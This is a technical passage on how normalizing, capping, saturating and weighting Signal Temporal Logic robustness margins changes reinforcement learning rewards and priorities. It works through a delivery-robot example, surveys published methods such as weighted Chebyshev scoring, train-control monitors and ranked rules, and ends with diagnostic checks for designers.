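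Tanh gives all the margins the same limits, but they can still fall on very different parts of the curve. With the battery in percent and s = 1, finishing with 24 percent charge gives tanh(4) = 0.999 and finishing with 60 percent gives 1.000, so the battery term hardly distinguishes them. With the battery as a fraction, the same two levels give 0.04 and 0.38. A piecewise linear function has the same problem unless someone sets its end points separately for each specification.

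In their later *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) point out that one specification may monitor acceleration and another distance. They assume that the lowest and highest robustness of each specification are known in advance, and scale all the values to lie between −Δ and Δ. This is again range normalization, which still requires inventing a maximum for clearance.

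### Caps in a sum and in a minimum

A sum is where a cap makes the most difference. The uncapped sum ranked trajectory C first, but with the battery as a fraction and a cap of 0.5 on every margin, C comes last:

| Trajectory | Clearance | Goal | Battery | Capped sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | **1.1** |
| B (detour) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | **1.04** |
| C (never arrives) | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.50 | **−1.0** |

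C's score stays at −1.0 however far it retreats from the obstacles. But with n predicates and a cap of c, surpluses in the others can still offset a shortfall of up to (n − 1) × c in one predicate, which is 1.0 here. A robot that stops 0.3 m outside the goal region with plenty of clearance and battery scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 for a robot that meets all three requirements with a margin of 0.2 in each.

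Lowering the cap reduces this trade, and a cap of zero, which is a hinge, eliminates it. The sum is then negative if the run misses any limit and zero otherwise, so A and B both score 0 and C scores −2.0. But with a hinge, a route with some room for error scores no higher than one that only just complies.

Using a single cap for all margins also makes the scores depend on the choice of units again. With the battery in percent, a cap of 0.5 means half a percentage point, so the detour, B, scores higher than A (1.5 versus 1.2).

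tanh limits the surplus in a sum as a cap does, but it also limits what a failure can cost. With the thresholds as scales, C scores 1.000 for clearance, −0.964 for the goal and 0.987 for the battery, or 1.02 in total. A run that satisfies the formula with 0.1 m of clearance, 0.2 m at the goal and 4 battery points to spare scores 0.197 for each, or 0.59 in total. The robot that never arrives gets the higher reward.

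A cap helps a sum over time in the same way. An earlier reward gave 10 for a delivery, subtracted 0.1 per second and added 0.1 times the clearance margin per second, so waiting in an open hall scored more than delivering. If the designer caps the clearance margin at 0.5 m, waiting for 40 seconds scores -2, while delivering in that time scores about 7.7. Any cap below 1 m gives waiting a negative score in this example. The designer has to apply the cap at each step, before adding, because by the time the total is finished, large clearance margins have already offset the time penalty.

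Inside a minimum, separate caps don't do what their numbers suggest. The minimum of several capped margins is

min(m₁, c₁, m₂, c₂, …)

so the smallest cap limits the whole reward, and the others have no effect. Suppose the designer decides that 0.5 m of surplus is enough for clearance and for the goal, and that 5 percentage points is enough for the battery, which the software stores as 0.05. No run can now score above 0.05. Once the robot keeps 0.55 m away from obstacles, more clearance earns nothing, although the designer meant to reward it up to 1 m.

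The fix is to divide each margin by its own cap and then cap the result at 1. A then scores 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, B scores 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, and clearance can earn reward up to the intended 1 m. The caps now also set the exchange rate between margins, but an engineer can at least choose them one requirement at a time, by deciding how much margin is enough.

In an "or", the largest cap limits the reward instead. In the rule for the bowl-pushing arm, capping the contact margin at 0.1 cuts the reward for never touching the bowl from about 80 to 0.1, and a careful push could match that. An idle arm still earns the full 0.1 without doing the task.

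### Too far away to notice

The slope of tanh(m/s) is (1 − tanh²(m/s))/s, which falls quickly:

| Size of the margin | Slope compared with its value at zero |
|---|---|
| s | 42% |
| 2s | 7% |
| 3s | 1% |
| 5s | 0.02% |

Tanh is meant to saturate for large positive margins, but it also saturates for large negative ones, so a robot far from its goal gets almost no signal about which way to go. With s = 1 m, moving from 2 m to 1 m from the goal raises the goal term by 0.76. Moving from 12 m to 11 m raises it by about 0.000000004, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Taking a minimum over the terms makes this worse. At that distance the goal term is the smallest, so the minimum hides clearance and battery. Because the goal term is also almost flat there, the learner gets no useful information about any of the three.

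Some learning algorithms rescale each batch of rewards, which can enlarge small differences. Rescaling also enlarges any random variation in the rewards, and it can't restore differences lost to rounding.

A larger s restores the signal far from the goal but weakens it inside the goal region. With s = 11 m, the step from 12 m to 11 m adds 0.04, but going from the edge of the goal region to its centre adds only 0.09, compared with 0.76 for s = 1 m. A designer can avoid this compromise by using a larger scale for shortfalls than for surpluses, which keeps the sign of every margin.

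Caps and hinges avoid the problem because they leave negative margins unchanged. A two-sided clip has a slope of exactly zero below −d, so with d = 0.5 m the delivery robot would get no signal until it came within 1.5 m of the goal.

### When outcomes are uncertain

The commuting proof covers only single trajectories. A learner maximizes an average over many trajectories, and the average of tanh is not tanh of the average, so the shape of the curve still matters after the minimum has been taken over each trajectory.

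Suppose one policy always achieves a robustness of 0.2. Another achieves 3 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2.

| Reward | Sure policy | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.2 | **2.2** |
| tanh, s = 1 | 0.20 | **0.64** |
| tanh, s = 0.1 | **0.96** | 0.60 |
| Cap at 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hinge | **0** | −0.2 |

Under plain robustness, the gamble scores much higher than the sure policy, although it breaks the specification in a fifth of its runs. The sure policy scores higher under tanh when s is below about 0.29, and under a cap when the cap is below 0.5. A designer might pick s = 1 because it looks neutral, but the gamble still scores higher at that setting.

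As s shrinks towards zero, the tanh reward approaches 1 for success and −1 for failure. If p is the probability of satisfying the formula, the average reward approaches 2p − 1, so the learner maximizes p. Bozkurt and colleagues prefer this objective to expected robustness. But a small s also removes the partial credit for near misses that helped Jones and colleagues' robot learn to alternate between two regions.

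The lower half of the tanh curve can encourage a different kind of risk. Suppose policy X breaks the clearance rule in 20 percent of its runs by passing an obstacle at 0.4 m, a margin of −0.1 m. Policy Y breaks it in only 16 percent, but by hitting the obstacle, a margin of −0.5 m. In all other runs, both have a margin of 0.2 m. Average robustness is 0.14 for X and 0.09 for Y, so X ranks first. With tanh and s = 0.1 m, X scores 0.62 and Y scores 0.65, so Y ranks first, because tanh penalizes a collision little more than a near miss. A cap at 0.2 m would limit the reward for surplus clearance and still rank X first.

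### Discounting the largest margin

Two groups limit surplus by comparing the margins with each other instead of transforming each one separately. Puranic and colleagues (2023) note that staying as far as possible from obstacles can delay a robot's arrival. Their objective is the sum of the robustness values minus λ times the sum of the differences between every pair, where λ is at least 0 and below 1. Three specifications with values of 3, 0 and 1 have the same sum as 2, 1 and 1, but their pairwise differences add up to 6 rather than 2, so the more even set scores higher when λ is above 0.

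Raising the largest of n values by 1 adds 1 to their sum and n − 1 to the total of their pairwise differences. With three specifications, extra surplus in the largest lowers the objective once λ is above 0.5. Puranic and colleagues call it undesirable to prefer a run that scores −1 on all three specifications to one that scores −1, 2 and −1. But their combined objective gives the first run −3 and the second −6λ, so the run that fails all three still scores higher when λ is above 0.5.

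Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a replacement for the minimum that also penalizes differences, and they developed it further in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (Singh and Saha, 2025). For an "and" of n parts, the score is

(sum of the margins − δ × erf(0.3 × δ)) / n

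where δ is the gap between the largest and smallest margin. The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve much like tanh, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When δ is small, the penalty almost vanishes and the score is close to the average. When δ is large, the penalty is almost the whole gap, which amounts to replacing the largest margin with a copy of the smallest.

If two margins are 1 and the third grows, the score changes like this:

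| Third margin | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The reward for surplus peaks when the gap is about 1.8, then falls to zero. Near the peak this behaves like a cap, except that the limit moves with the smallest margin and exceeding it lowers the reward. The 1.8 has no unit, so the gap could be between a margin in metres and one in battery points.

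The formula discounts only the largest margin, so a second large margin can still offset a failure. Combining the delivery robot's three margins this way, with the battery in percent, gives A a score of 0.40 and C a score of 0.33. C's score is positive even though C never reaches the goal region. With one more metre of clearance, C would score 0.67 and beat A. With the battery as a fraction, C scores −1.16.

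Singh and Saha acknowledge that their score is not sound, but argue that a reward doesn't need to be. A policy can learn the desired behavior from a specification that is too strict to satisfy, even though every reward is then negative. This is a good reason not to worry about where zero lies, but it doesn't address the objection that a failed run can outrank a successful one.

They trained six simulated robots with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and compared their score with the ordinary minimum and three other replacements. Most of the formulas combine a speed requirement with limits on posture. The four-legged Ant, for instance, must exceed 0.2 m/s at some point within 5 time steps and keep its body between 0.2 m and 1 m high for 10. The results for the minimum and the new score are averages over 100 test runs:

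| Robot | Distance, minimum | Distance, new score | Ordinary robustness, minimum | Ordinary robustness, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 308 | 542 | 7.30 | 12.04 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 17.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 85.0 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Walker | 8.6 | 18.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 7.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 26.8 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Every robot travelled further with the new score, and the five with safety limits stayed within them in at least 99 of 100 runs. The Ant's formula helps explain the difference. Its height margin can't exceed 0.4 m, the value midway between the two height limits, so when the minimum is used, going faster than 0.6 m/s adds no reward. The new score keeps increasing with speed until the speed margin is about 1.8 above the smallest margin.

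Here the experimenters wanted over-satisfaction. The formula requires 0.2 m/s, but they judged the robots partly by distance traveled, so a reward that increases with surplus speed has an advantage. Rewarding surplus speed would have been a disadvantage if the extra speed had been wasteful.

The comparison doesn't isolate the treatment of large margins either. HalfCheetah's formula has only one predicate, a minimum speed, so its gain can't come from balancing unlike margins. It may come from the new versions of "always" and "eventually", which average over time. The test runs also don't show how much the result varies between training sessions. For HalfCheetah with the new score, Singh and Saha report a distance of 542 in the main comparison but 416 in a separate test of training length, apparently after the same million steps.

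## How do scaling and saturation change a specification's priorities?

Dividing a margin by a positive number, capping it above zero or passing it through tanh keeps its sign, so none of these changes which trajectories satisfy the formula. If the reward is the robustness of the whole episode, every satisfying run also still outscores every violating run. But the order within each of those two groups can change, depending on the transformation:

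| Transformation | Which runs satisfy the formula | Two runs, one better on every margin | Two runs, each better on some margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tanh on every margin | Unchanged | Same order | Same order |
| A separate positive scale for each predicate | Unchanged | Same order | Order can flip |
| A sign-preserving function that sometimes falls as the margin grows, such as 1/m for positive m | Unchanged | Order can flip | Order can flip |

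A designer can rank either of two such satisfying runs first by choosing a separate scale for each margin. Dividing the margins by A's own values (0.2 m, 0.8 m and 40 points) gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.1, because B has only a tenth of A's battery margin. Dividing them by B's values (1.0 m, 0.6 m and 4 points) gives B a score of 1 and A a score of 0.2.

If outcomes are deterministic, at least one trajectory satisfies the formula, and training finds the highest-scoring policy, then that policy satisfies the formula under any sign-preserving transformation. The scales can still determine which satisfying policy training finds. This guarantee fails if outcomes are random or the designer adds a separate task reward. If no trajectory satisfies the formula, the scales help determine which requirement the robot breaks.

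### The minimum as a weighted Chebyshev problem

A robot that should keep well clear of obstacles and also save its battery has two objectives, and usually no single route is best for both. Multi-objective optimization therefore looks for Pareto-optimal solutions, which can't improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Together they form the Pareto front. One standard way to pick a point on the front is the weighted Chebyshev method (also spelled Tchebycheff), which Steuer and Choo (1983), in *An interactive weighted Tchebycheff procedure for multiple objective programming*, built into a procedure for decision makers. It gives each objective a reference value and a positive weight, and makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible:

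minimize max(w₁ × (reference₁ − value₁), w₂ × (reference₂ − value₂), …)

Flipping the signs gives an equivalent problem:

maximize min(w₁ × (value₁ − reference₁), w₂ × (value₂ − reference₂), …)

If the reference values are the limits in the predicates, each difference is a margin, and the second line is the robustness of an "and" formula with scaled margins. For an upper limit, such as the one on distance to the goal, the value and the reference both take a minus sign. Dividing a margin by s is the same as giving it a weight of 1/s, so choosing a normalization means choosing Chebyshev weights. Leaving the margins raw also sets the weights, because 1 m then counts as much as one percentage point.

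The textbook method usually puts the reference at or beyond the best possible value, whereas a robot can do better than an STL limit. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, allows the reference to be any level the user wants, attainable or not. For an objective to be maximized, one of his scoring functions is

(value − reference) / (highest value − reference)

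This is range normalization. Wierzbicki shows that scoring by the smallest of these ratios amounts to minimizing a weighted Chebyshev distance from the highest values. In the delivery example, A falls short of the best values (5.5 m of clearance, 0 m from the goal and a full battery) by 4.8 m, 0.2 m and 40 points. Dividing these shortfalls by the same ranges as before gives 0.96, 0.2 and 0.5. The largest is 0.96, which is 1 minus A's range-normalized score of 0.04.

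Kaya, Noakes and Zhang (2023) state in *Multi-objective Variational Curves* that, for two objectives, a solution is weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when it solves the weighted Chebyshev problem for some positive weights. Weakly Pareto-optimal means that no other solution is better on both objectives. Weighted sums don't have this property. Suppose three routes have scaled margins of (0.9, 0.1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). The middle route is Pareto-optimal, but any weighted average of its margins is 0.4, and one of the other two always averages at least 0.5, so no weighted sum selects it. Maximizing the smaller margin, with equal weights, does select it. A test in *SURF* (2026) used evenly spaced weights on two fronts that bend inward in this way. Weighted sums found only the two end points of each front, while the Chebyshev method found 16 different points.

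Kaya and colleagues' reference values lie below anything the two costs can reach, but a similar result holds for STL limits. Take any Pareto-optimal run that satisfies the delivery formula, and divide each requirement's margin by that run's margin on it. The run then scores 1, and no other run can score more, because a higher-scoring run would have to beat it on every margin. So every Pareto-optimal run that satisfies the formula is best, or tied for best, under some choice of scales. This argument covers requirements joined by "and". With an "or", the scales also influence which branch the robot chooses, as they did for the arm that could score well by never touching the bowl.

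A weakly Pareto-optimal solution can sometimes be improved on one margin without losing anything on the others. Two routes with a clearance margin of 0.2 m get the same score even if one ends with 60 percent battery and the other with 45, because clearance is the smallest scaled margin and alone sets the score. If only one solution has the highest score, it is fully Pareto-optimal, as *Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022) points out, but ties are common enough in practice that Wierzbicki advises using the plain minimum "with extreme care, if at all". He adds a small multiple of the sum of the scaled margins to the minimum, which breaks the tie in favor of the fuller battery.

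That addition makes the sign unreliable. Suppose the multiple is 0.01 and the designer uses threshold normalization. A robot that passes an obstacle at 0.495 m falls 1 percent short of the clearance limit, so its scaled margin is −0.01. If its other two scaled margins are 0.5 and 1.0, the added term is 0.0149 and the total is 0.0049, which is positive even though the run breaks the rule.

In an earlier working paper, *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, Wierzbicki accepts that the solution depends on the scales but treats this as a technical matter, not necessarily a choice of priorities. In his procedure, a person looks at the proposed solution, changes the desired levels and asks for another, so a poor scale does little lasting harm. Reinforcement learning rarely works like this, because each new proposal takes another training run and the designer can't freely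 move the 0.5 m clearance limit if it is a safety rule.

### Exchange rates

Only the relative size of the weights affects the ranking, so the weights act as exchange rates. For the delivery robot, one metre of clearance counts as much as 1 percentage point of battery with raw percentages, 100 with raw fractions, 16 with range normalization and 40 with threshold normalization.

A and B switch ranks at 5 cm per point, which is 20 points per metre on this scale. B scores higher below that rate and A above it, which explains the earlier flips caused by data formats, sensor range, the point from which the robot measures clearance, and the choice of reference runs. The flip between a 12 m and a 20 m building depends instead on the exchange rate between clearance and goal distance, because B's smallest scaled margin in the larger building is at the goal.

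A real robot can choose from more than two routes. Suppose it can take any route between A and B, with the clearance margin rising steadily from 0.2 m to 1.0 m as the battery margin falls from 40 points to 4. Ignoring the goal requirement, the best route at each exchange rate is:

| Scaling | Battery points per metre of clearance | Better of A and B | Clearance margin on the best route | Battery margin on the best route |
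|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, battery in percent | 1 | B | 1.00 m | 4.0 points |
| Range normalization | 16 | B | 0.80 m | 12.9 points |
| Threshold normalization | 40 | A | 0.58 m | 23.1 points |
| Raw, battery as a fraction | 100 | A | 0.34 m | 33.8 points |

All four routes satisfy the formula. In the last three rows, the best route makes the two scaled margins equal, so the battery margin divided by the clearance margin gives the exchange rate, apart from rounding. Among routes that satisfy the formula, the reward therefore determines how the robot divides its surplus between clearance and battery.

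At the extremes, changing the exchange rate doesn't change the route. Any rate below 4 points per metre gives the full detour, and any rate above 200 gives the direct route. Kaya and colleagues describe the same effect for Chebyshev weights, where all weights on the same side of a certain interval lead to the same end point of the front. A designer who tries two scales and gets the same policy may have picked both from the same extreme.

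### When requirements conflict

If the requirements don't conflict, the scales don't affect which run is best. A route with a clearance margin of 1.0 m, a goal margin of 0.8 m and a battery margin of 40 points would be at least as good as A and B on every requirement, so no positive scales could rank either above it. Scales can still affect how easily a learner finds that route. If improving one margin reduces another but the robot can still meet every requirement, the scales determine which acceptable run ranks highest. They matter most when the robot can't meet every requirement, because they help determine which one it breaks.

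Suppose a pallet blocks part of the delivery robot's aisle. The robot can squeeze past at 0.3 m, which is 0.2 m too close, and finish with 60 percent battery. Or it can go round with plenty of clearance and finish with 14 percent, which is 6 points too low. Both runs reach the goal. The table gives both scores in battery points, to make them comparable:

| Battery points per metre of clearance | Squeeze past | Go round | Higher score |
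|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −6 | Squeeze past |
| 16 | −3.2 | −6 | Squeeze past |
| 40 | −8 | −6 | Go round |
| 100 | −20 | −6 | Go round |

A high exchange rate favors the route with more clearance among these failed runs, whereas among successful runs it favored A, which has little clearance to spare. The rate reverses its effect because a large weight on clearance magnifies both surpluses and shortfalls. Clearance then rarely determines the minimum in a successful run, but even a small shortfall can greatly lower the score of a failed one. The weight on a margin in a minimum therefore doesn't directly express how important the requirement is.

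The designer can fix this by setting different rates for surpluses and shortfalls. Wierzbicki's scoring functions allow this because their slope can change at the reference level. The designer could use 16 points per metre above the limits, to encourage generous clearance when there is battery to spare, and 40 points per metre below the limits, to keep the robot from squeezing past the pallet.

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) describe a car that must either cross the lane boundary or stop making progress because a broken-down vehicle blocks its lane. They list the weighted Chebyshev method among the usual ways to set priorities, but object that weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and often need normalization, which makes tuning much harder. The pallet example supports the first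 two objections, because the same weight has opposite effects depending on whether the aisle is clear.

*Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a car that must yield to an ambulance, stay on its side of a double yellow line and keep a minimum clearance. In a narrow lane, it may not be able to do all three. A planner that treats the rules as strict then finds no solution and typically stops, which can block the ambulance. Wu and Lyu divide the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable. Their planner lets the robustness of each negotiable rule fall below zero and minimizes the sum of these shortfalls.

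They acknowledge that several plans can have the same smallest sum but break different rules, and compare such plans by their consequences, such as the risk of a collision with each road user. The sum also depends on units. If both of the delivery robot's rules were negotiable, squeezing past the pallet would have a shortfall of 0.2, while going round would have a shortfall of 6 with the battery in percent and 0.06 with the battery as a fraction. The battery's units would again decide whether the robot squeezed past, even though the planner is supposed to be finding the smallest violation at this stage.

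### A train-control model as a reward

Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with different scalings of the same safety rules. They took the rules from a formally verified model of a train protection system instead of writing them in STL. The model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions, such as when to brake, with continuous motion. The ModelPlex method turns such a model into a monitor, a formula of inequalities that checks whether a chosen action is allowed. Qian and Mitsch compute the monitor's score with minima and maxima, as in STL.

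The monitor lets the vehicle accelerate or brake within its physical limits while it is below the speed limit. Above the limit, the vehicle must not accelerate. It must brake fully when its distance to the next speed limit is no more than

(v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1) × (Aε²/2 + vε)

where v is the current speed, d is the next speed limit, A and B are the strongest acceleration and braking, and ε is the time between decisions. The first term is the distance needed to brake from v to d. The second allows for the time before the vehicle can react. With the values from their experiment (A and B both 3 m/s², and ε = 0.1 s), a car travelling at 80 km/h must start braking about 66 m before a 40 km/h zone.

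This monitor can therefore take a single minimum over a speed, an acceleration and a distance. Qian and Mitsch note that the formal model does not specify how important each one is. For instance, they would penalize speeding more than a breach of the model's braking assumptions, because better brakes than the model assumes are harmless.

The rule about full braking also causes masking, because it is an equality. The acceleration must be exactly −B, so the margin is zero when the vehicle complies, which would hide every positive margin in an ordinary minimum. Qian and Mitsch leave an equality out of the minimum when it holds. When it doesn't hold, the score is minus the size of the error.

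Their basic reward ignores positive margins, in effect applying a hinge to the safety score. The agent receives the goal reward for every action, plus the negative safety score if the action violates the monitor. They don't reward positive scores because the safety score is highest deep inside the safe region, so rewarding it could make the agent too cautious to make progress. They point out that the balance between progress and safety then depends entirely on the relative size of the two rewards. In the experiment, they subtract a further 1 from the safety score to try to make violations outweigh the goal reward.

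#### Scaling that keeps every sign

Qian and Mitsch define scaling functions, which may change a safety score in any way that preserves its sign and keeps zero at zero. One of their examples leaves positive scores alone and cubes negative ones, so −2 becomes −8. They call this a strong penalty, but it weakens small violations, since −0.5 becomes −0.125. Another replaces each positive score r with 1/r, to encourage driving just below a speed limit. A margin of 1 then scores 1 and a margin of 10 scores 0.1, which reverses the order of all the safe states. The reward also grows without limit as the margin approaches zero, so the highest-scoring safe states are those closest to a violation. A third function peaks at a margin of 1.5, for designers who want the vehicle to keep a set distance from the limit.

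A function applied to the whole monitor acts after the minima and maxima have selected the binding predicate. To change the priorities among predicates, Qian and Mitsch apply the function only to the parts of the formula that contain chosen variables. They state without proof that this component-wise scaling also preserves the sign of the monitor's score.

The version in their experiment emphasizes speed. It replaces the excess over the limit with its cube root when the excess is less than 1 unit and with its cube when it is larger, which increases the penalty in both cases. Unlike division by a constant, this function is tied to a particular unit. Driving 0.5 m/s too fast gives a penalty of about 0.8 if speed is measured in m/s, but about 5.8 if it is measured in km/h, where the same excess is 1.8. At 2 m/s over, the two penalties are 8 and 373. How much speeding counts relative to the other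 margins therefore depends on both the unit and the size of the violation.

#### The driving experiment

Qian and Mitsch tested the rewards in LongiControl, a simulator in which an agent sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds and has to drive as fast as the speed limits allow. The limit was 50 km/h for the first 250 m, 80 km/h up to 500 m, 40 km/h up to 750 m and 50 km/h after that. The baseline was the simulator's own reward, which penalizes slow driving, energy use, jerky acceleration and speeding. For the other agents, Qian and Mitsch replaced the speeding penalty with a safety score from the monitor. They trained all the agents with soft actor-critic.

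They also configured the monitor in two ways. The normal configuration requires the car to slow down before a lower limit begins. The other, which they describe as deliberately unusual, only requires the car to meet the current limit by the end of that limit's zone. They chose the second to make the monitor's influence on the learned behavior easy to recognize.

| Safety part of the reward | Monitor | Epochs to converge | Reward at convergence | Monitor violations |
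|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own speeding penalty | None | 3,000 | −200 | – |
| Hinge | Normal | 1,250 | −300 | Some agents, where the next limit was lower |
| Hinge | Unusual | 1,750 | −325 | None |
| Speed-emphasizing scaling | Unusual | 3,000 | −310 | On entering the 40 km/h zone |
| Potential-based bonus | Unusual | 2,250 | −300 | None |

(The potential-based bonus works like the one in PlatoLTL, with the safety score as the potential.)

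The rewards at convergence aren't comparable, because each agent trained on a different reward. The convergence times are also hard to interpret, since the baseline's learning rate was ten times that of the other agents. When Qian and Mitsch scored all the agents with the simulator's own reward, the baseline did best. It also drove closest to the speed limits, while the agents trained with the monitor generally left a larger gap. So ignoring positive margins didn't make them less cautious than the baseline. But whether the hinge reduced caution is unknown, because the experiment had no matching agent that was rewarded for surplus margin.

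The agent with speed-emphasizing scaling reached 80 km/h towards the end of the 80 km/h zone and then violated the monitor as it entered the 40 km/h zone. The scaling preserved the sign of every safety score, so this still counted as a violation. But the agent maximizes its total reward over many steps, and the penalty for a short violation may not outweigh what the agent gains by driving fast. Qian and Mitsch say brief violations occurred in their experiments when the penalty was too low.

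The unusual configuration made this failure more likely, because the monitor didn't require the car to slow down in advance. But the hinge agent and the potential-based agent used the same configuration without violating the monitor, so it can't be the whole explanation. The comparison suggests that scaling changed the learned behavior, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens, because the results are averages over five evaluation runs at the end of training and the paper doesn't report how the outcome varies across repeated training with each reward.

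### Checks for a designer

The easiest check is to print the exchange rates before training. For the delivery robot with threshold normalization, 1 m of clearance is worth 2 m at the goal or 40 battery points. A robot operator can judge these rates without knowing any temporal logic. For example, passing a shelf with 0.2 m to spare counts as being as close to failure as finishing with 8 battery points to spare. If the operator disagrees, the scales are wrong. The designer should ask separately about shortfalls, such as whether passing 0.2 m too close is as bad as finishing 8 points too low. For a curve like the cube, the rate changes with the size of the margin, so the printout should show rates for several sizes.

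During training, the program can log which predicate is binding in each episode. This takes little extra work because the program already computes all the margins. For trajectory A with raw margins in percent, the entry would be "clearance, 0.2 m, at 20 seconds". If one predicate binds in almost every episode and its margin stops improving, the learner may be stuck on a requirement that it can't improve. Separate counts for successful and failed episodes are useful because a scale affects surpluses and shortfalls differently.

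The designer can easily test a change of units on saved runs before retraining a policy. This involves converting one signal and its limit to another unit, recomputing the scales and scoring the same runs again. If the normalization removes the effect of the unit, the scores stay the same apart from rounding. If the scores change, the designer should count how many pairs of runs change order in the ranking, then retrain with the new unit. Each version needs several random seeds, because an ordinary difference between training runs could otherwise look like an effect of the unit. A useful second test is to double and halve an exchange rate, which shows whether the policy depends on a number that nobody can justify precisely.

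Finally, the designer should report how often the policy satisfies each predicate, along with its worst margin in the original unit. Two delivery policies might both satisfy the whole formula in 90 percent of runs, but one fails by returning with 18 percent battery and the other by hitting shelves. The average robustness score could be higher for the policy that hits shelves. The designer should count satisfaction per run, because "always" allows no exceptions. A car that speeds for two seconds of a one-minute trip obeys the limit 97 percent of the time but still breaks the rule.

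## Can a reward avoid comparing unlike margins?

A designer who can't justify an exchange rate between metres of clearance and percentage points of battery charge might prefer a reward that doesn't need one. Researchers have tried importance weights, ranked rules, constraints, sums in place of minima, and rewards for progress through the formula. Some of these remove the unit from part of the calculation, but all of them leave the designer with a choice that the formula doesn't determine.

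### Importance weights

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, write the designer's priorities into the formula. Each part of an "and" gets a positive weight, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. If part i has weight wᵢ and robustness rᵢ, the weighted robustness of the "and" is the smallest of these values:

| Part i | Value |
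|---|---|
| Satisfied (rᵢ above 0) | (1 − wᵢ) × rᵢ |
| Violated (rᵢ below 0) | wᵢ × rᵢ |

A large weight shrinks a surplus and magnifies a shortfall, so in both cases the important part is more likely to bind. Chebyshev weights don't do this because they multiply surpluses and shortfalls alike. The sign still shows whether the formula is true, because every factor lies between 0 and 1.

One of the paper's examples requires a signal to stay above 1, with weight 4, and below 3, with weight 2. One run drops 0.5 below the lower limit, and another rises 0.75 above the upper limit. Ordinary robustness ranks the first run higher (−0.5 versus −0.75), while weighted robustness ranks the second higher (−0.25 versus −0.33).

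Both limits apply to the same signal there, so "twice as important" has a clear meaning. The phrase has no clear meaning for the delivery robot in front of the pallet, which can either squeeze past 0.2 m too close or go round and finish 6 battery points short. With clearance weighted 2 to 1 over battery, squeezing past scores −0.13, while going round scores −2 if battery is measured in percent and −0.02 if it is measured as a fraction. To make the robot go round, the designer needs a weight ratio above 30 to 1 with percent, but only above 0.3 to 1 with fractions. The weights therefore express relative importance only if the margins are already comparable.

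This problem doesn't arise in the paper's demonstrations. In one, a car must either drive through a blocked area or leave its lane, and both violations have the same size, so the weights alone determine which it does. In another, a simulated robot chooses between two regions placed symmetrically around its starting direction and visits the one with the higher weight.

Weights can also apply to moments in time. The delivery formula doesn't reward an early arrival, but weights that shrink over the interval would. All the margins inside "eventually at the goal" are in metres, so comparing them needs no conversion. But the weights in an interval also add up to 1, so a success at one of 40 equally weighted moments keeps only a fortieth of its margin. The goal would then determine the value of the surrounding "and" much more often, and the exchange rate between the goal and the other requirements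 would depend on the number of time steps.

### Ranking the rules

A designer may know that clearance matters more than battery without knowing how much more. A ranked list of rules, sometimes called a rulebook, requires only the order. Its lexicographic ordering compares two runs on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Halder and colleagues, who described the car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle, use this kind of ordering to plan the car's motion.

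Each rule is compared only with itself, so no unit can change the result. But raw margins almost never tie. If clearance has top priority, trajectory C ranks highest because of its 5 m of surplus, although it never reaches the goal. The designer has to apply a hinge to the margins before comparing them, so that all runs that satisfy a rule tie on it. A and B then tie on every rule, C loses on the goal rule, and the robot facing the pallet goes around it regardless of the battery's unit.

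The order can also be too strict. A run that passes a shelf at 0.49 m and finishes with 60 percent battery loses to one that passes at 0.51 m and finishes with 1 percent. The designer could ignore clearance shortfalls below 2 cm, which adds a number but keeps it within one predicate. The tolerance has to be measured from the limit. If two runs tie whenever they differ by less than 1 cm, the ranking can go in circles:

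| Run | Clearance shortfall | Battery shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 3 points |
| 2 | 0.8 cm | 2 points |
| 3 | 1.6 cm | 1 point |

Run 2 beats run 1 on battery, run 3 beats run 2 on battery, and run 1 beats run 3 on clearance.

A reinforcement learner also needs a single number. One option is to give 4 points for satisfying the clearance rule, 2 for the goal and 1 for the battery. Each rule is worth more than all the lower ones together, so the total preserves their order of priority. But this gives no partial credit, so a robot that stops 2 m from its goal scores the same as one that never sets off.

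Another option is to give each rule a score between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the scores of all the rules above it:

clearance + clearance × goal + clearance × goal × battery

Progress towards the goal then counts for less while the robot is too close to an obstacle. But this relaxes the order, because a full delivery with a clearance score of 0.9 earns 2.7, while a run that keeps its distance and makes no progress earns 1. The designer also still has to choose a scale, by deciding how many centimetres of shortfall reduce the clearance score to 0.9. If the task has a separate reward for success, the total reward here can serve as a potential, like the scaled margins in *PlatoLTL*, and a poor scale then only slows learning.

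### Separate constraints

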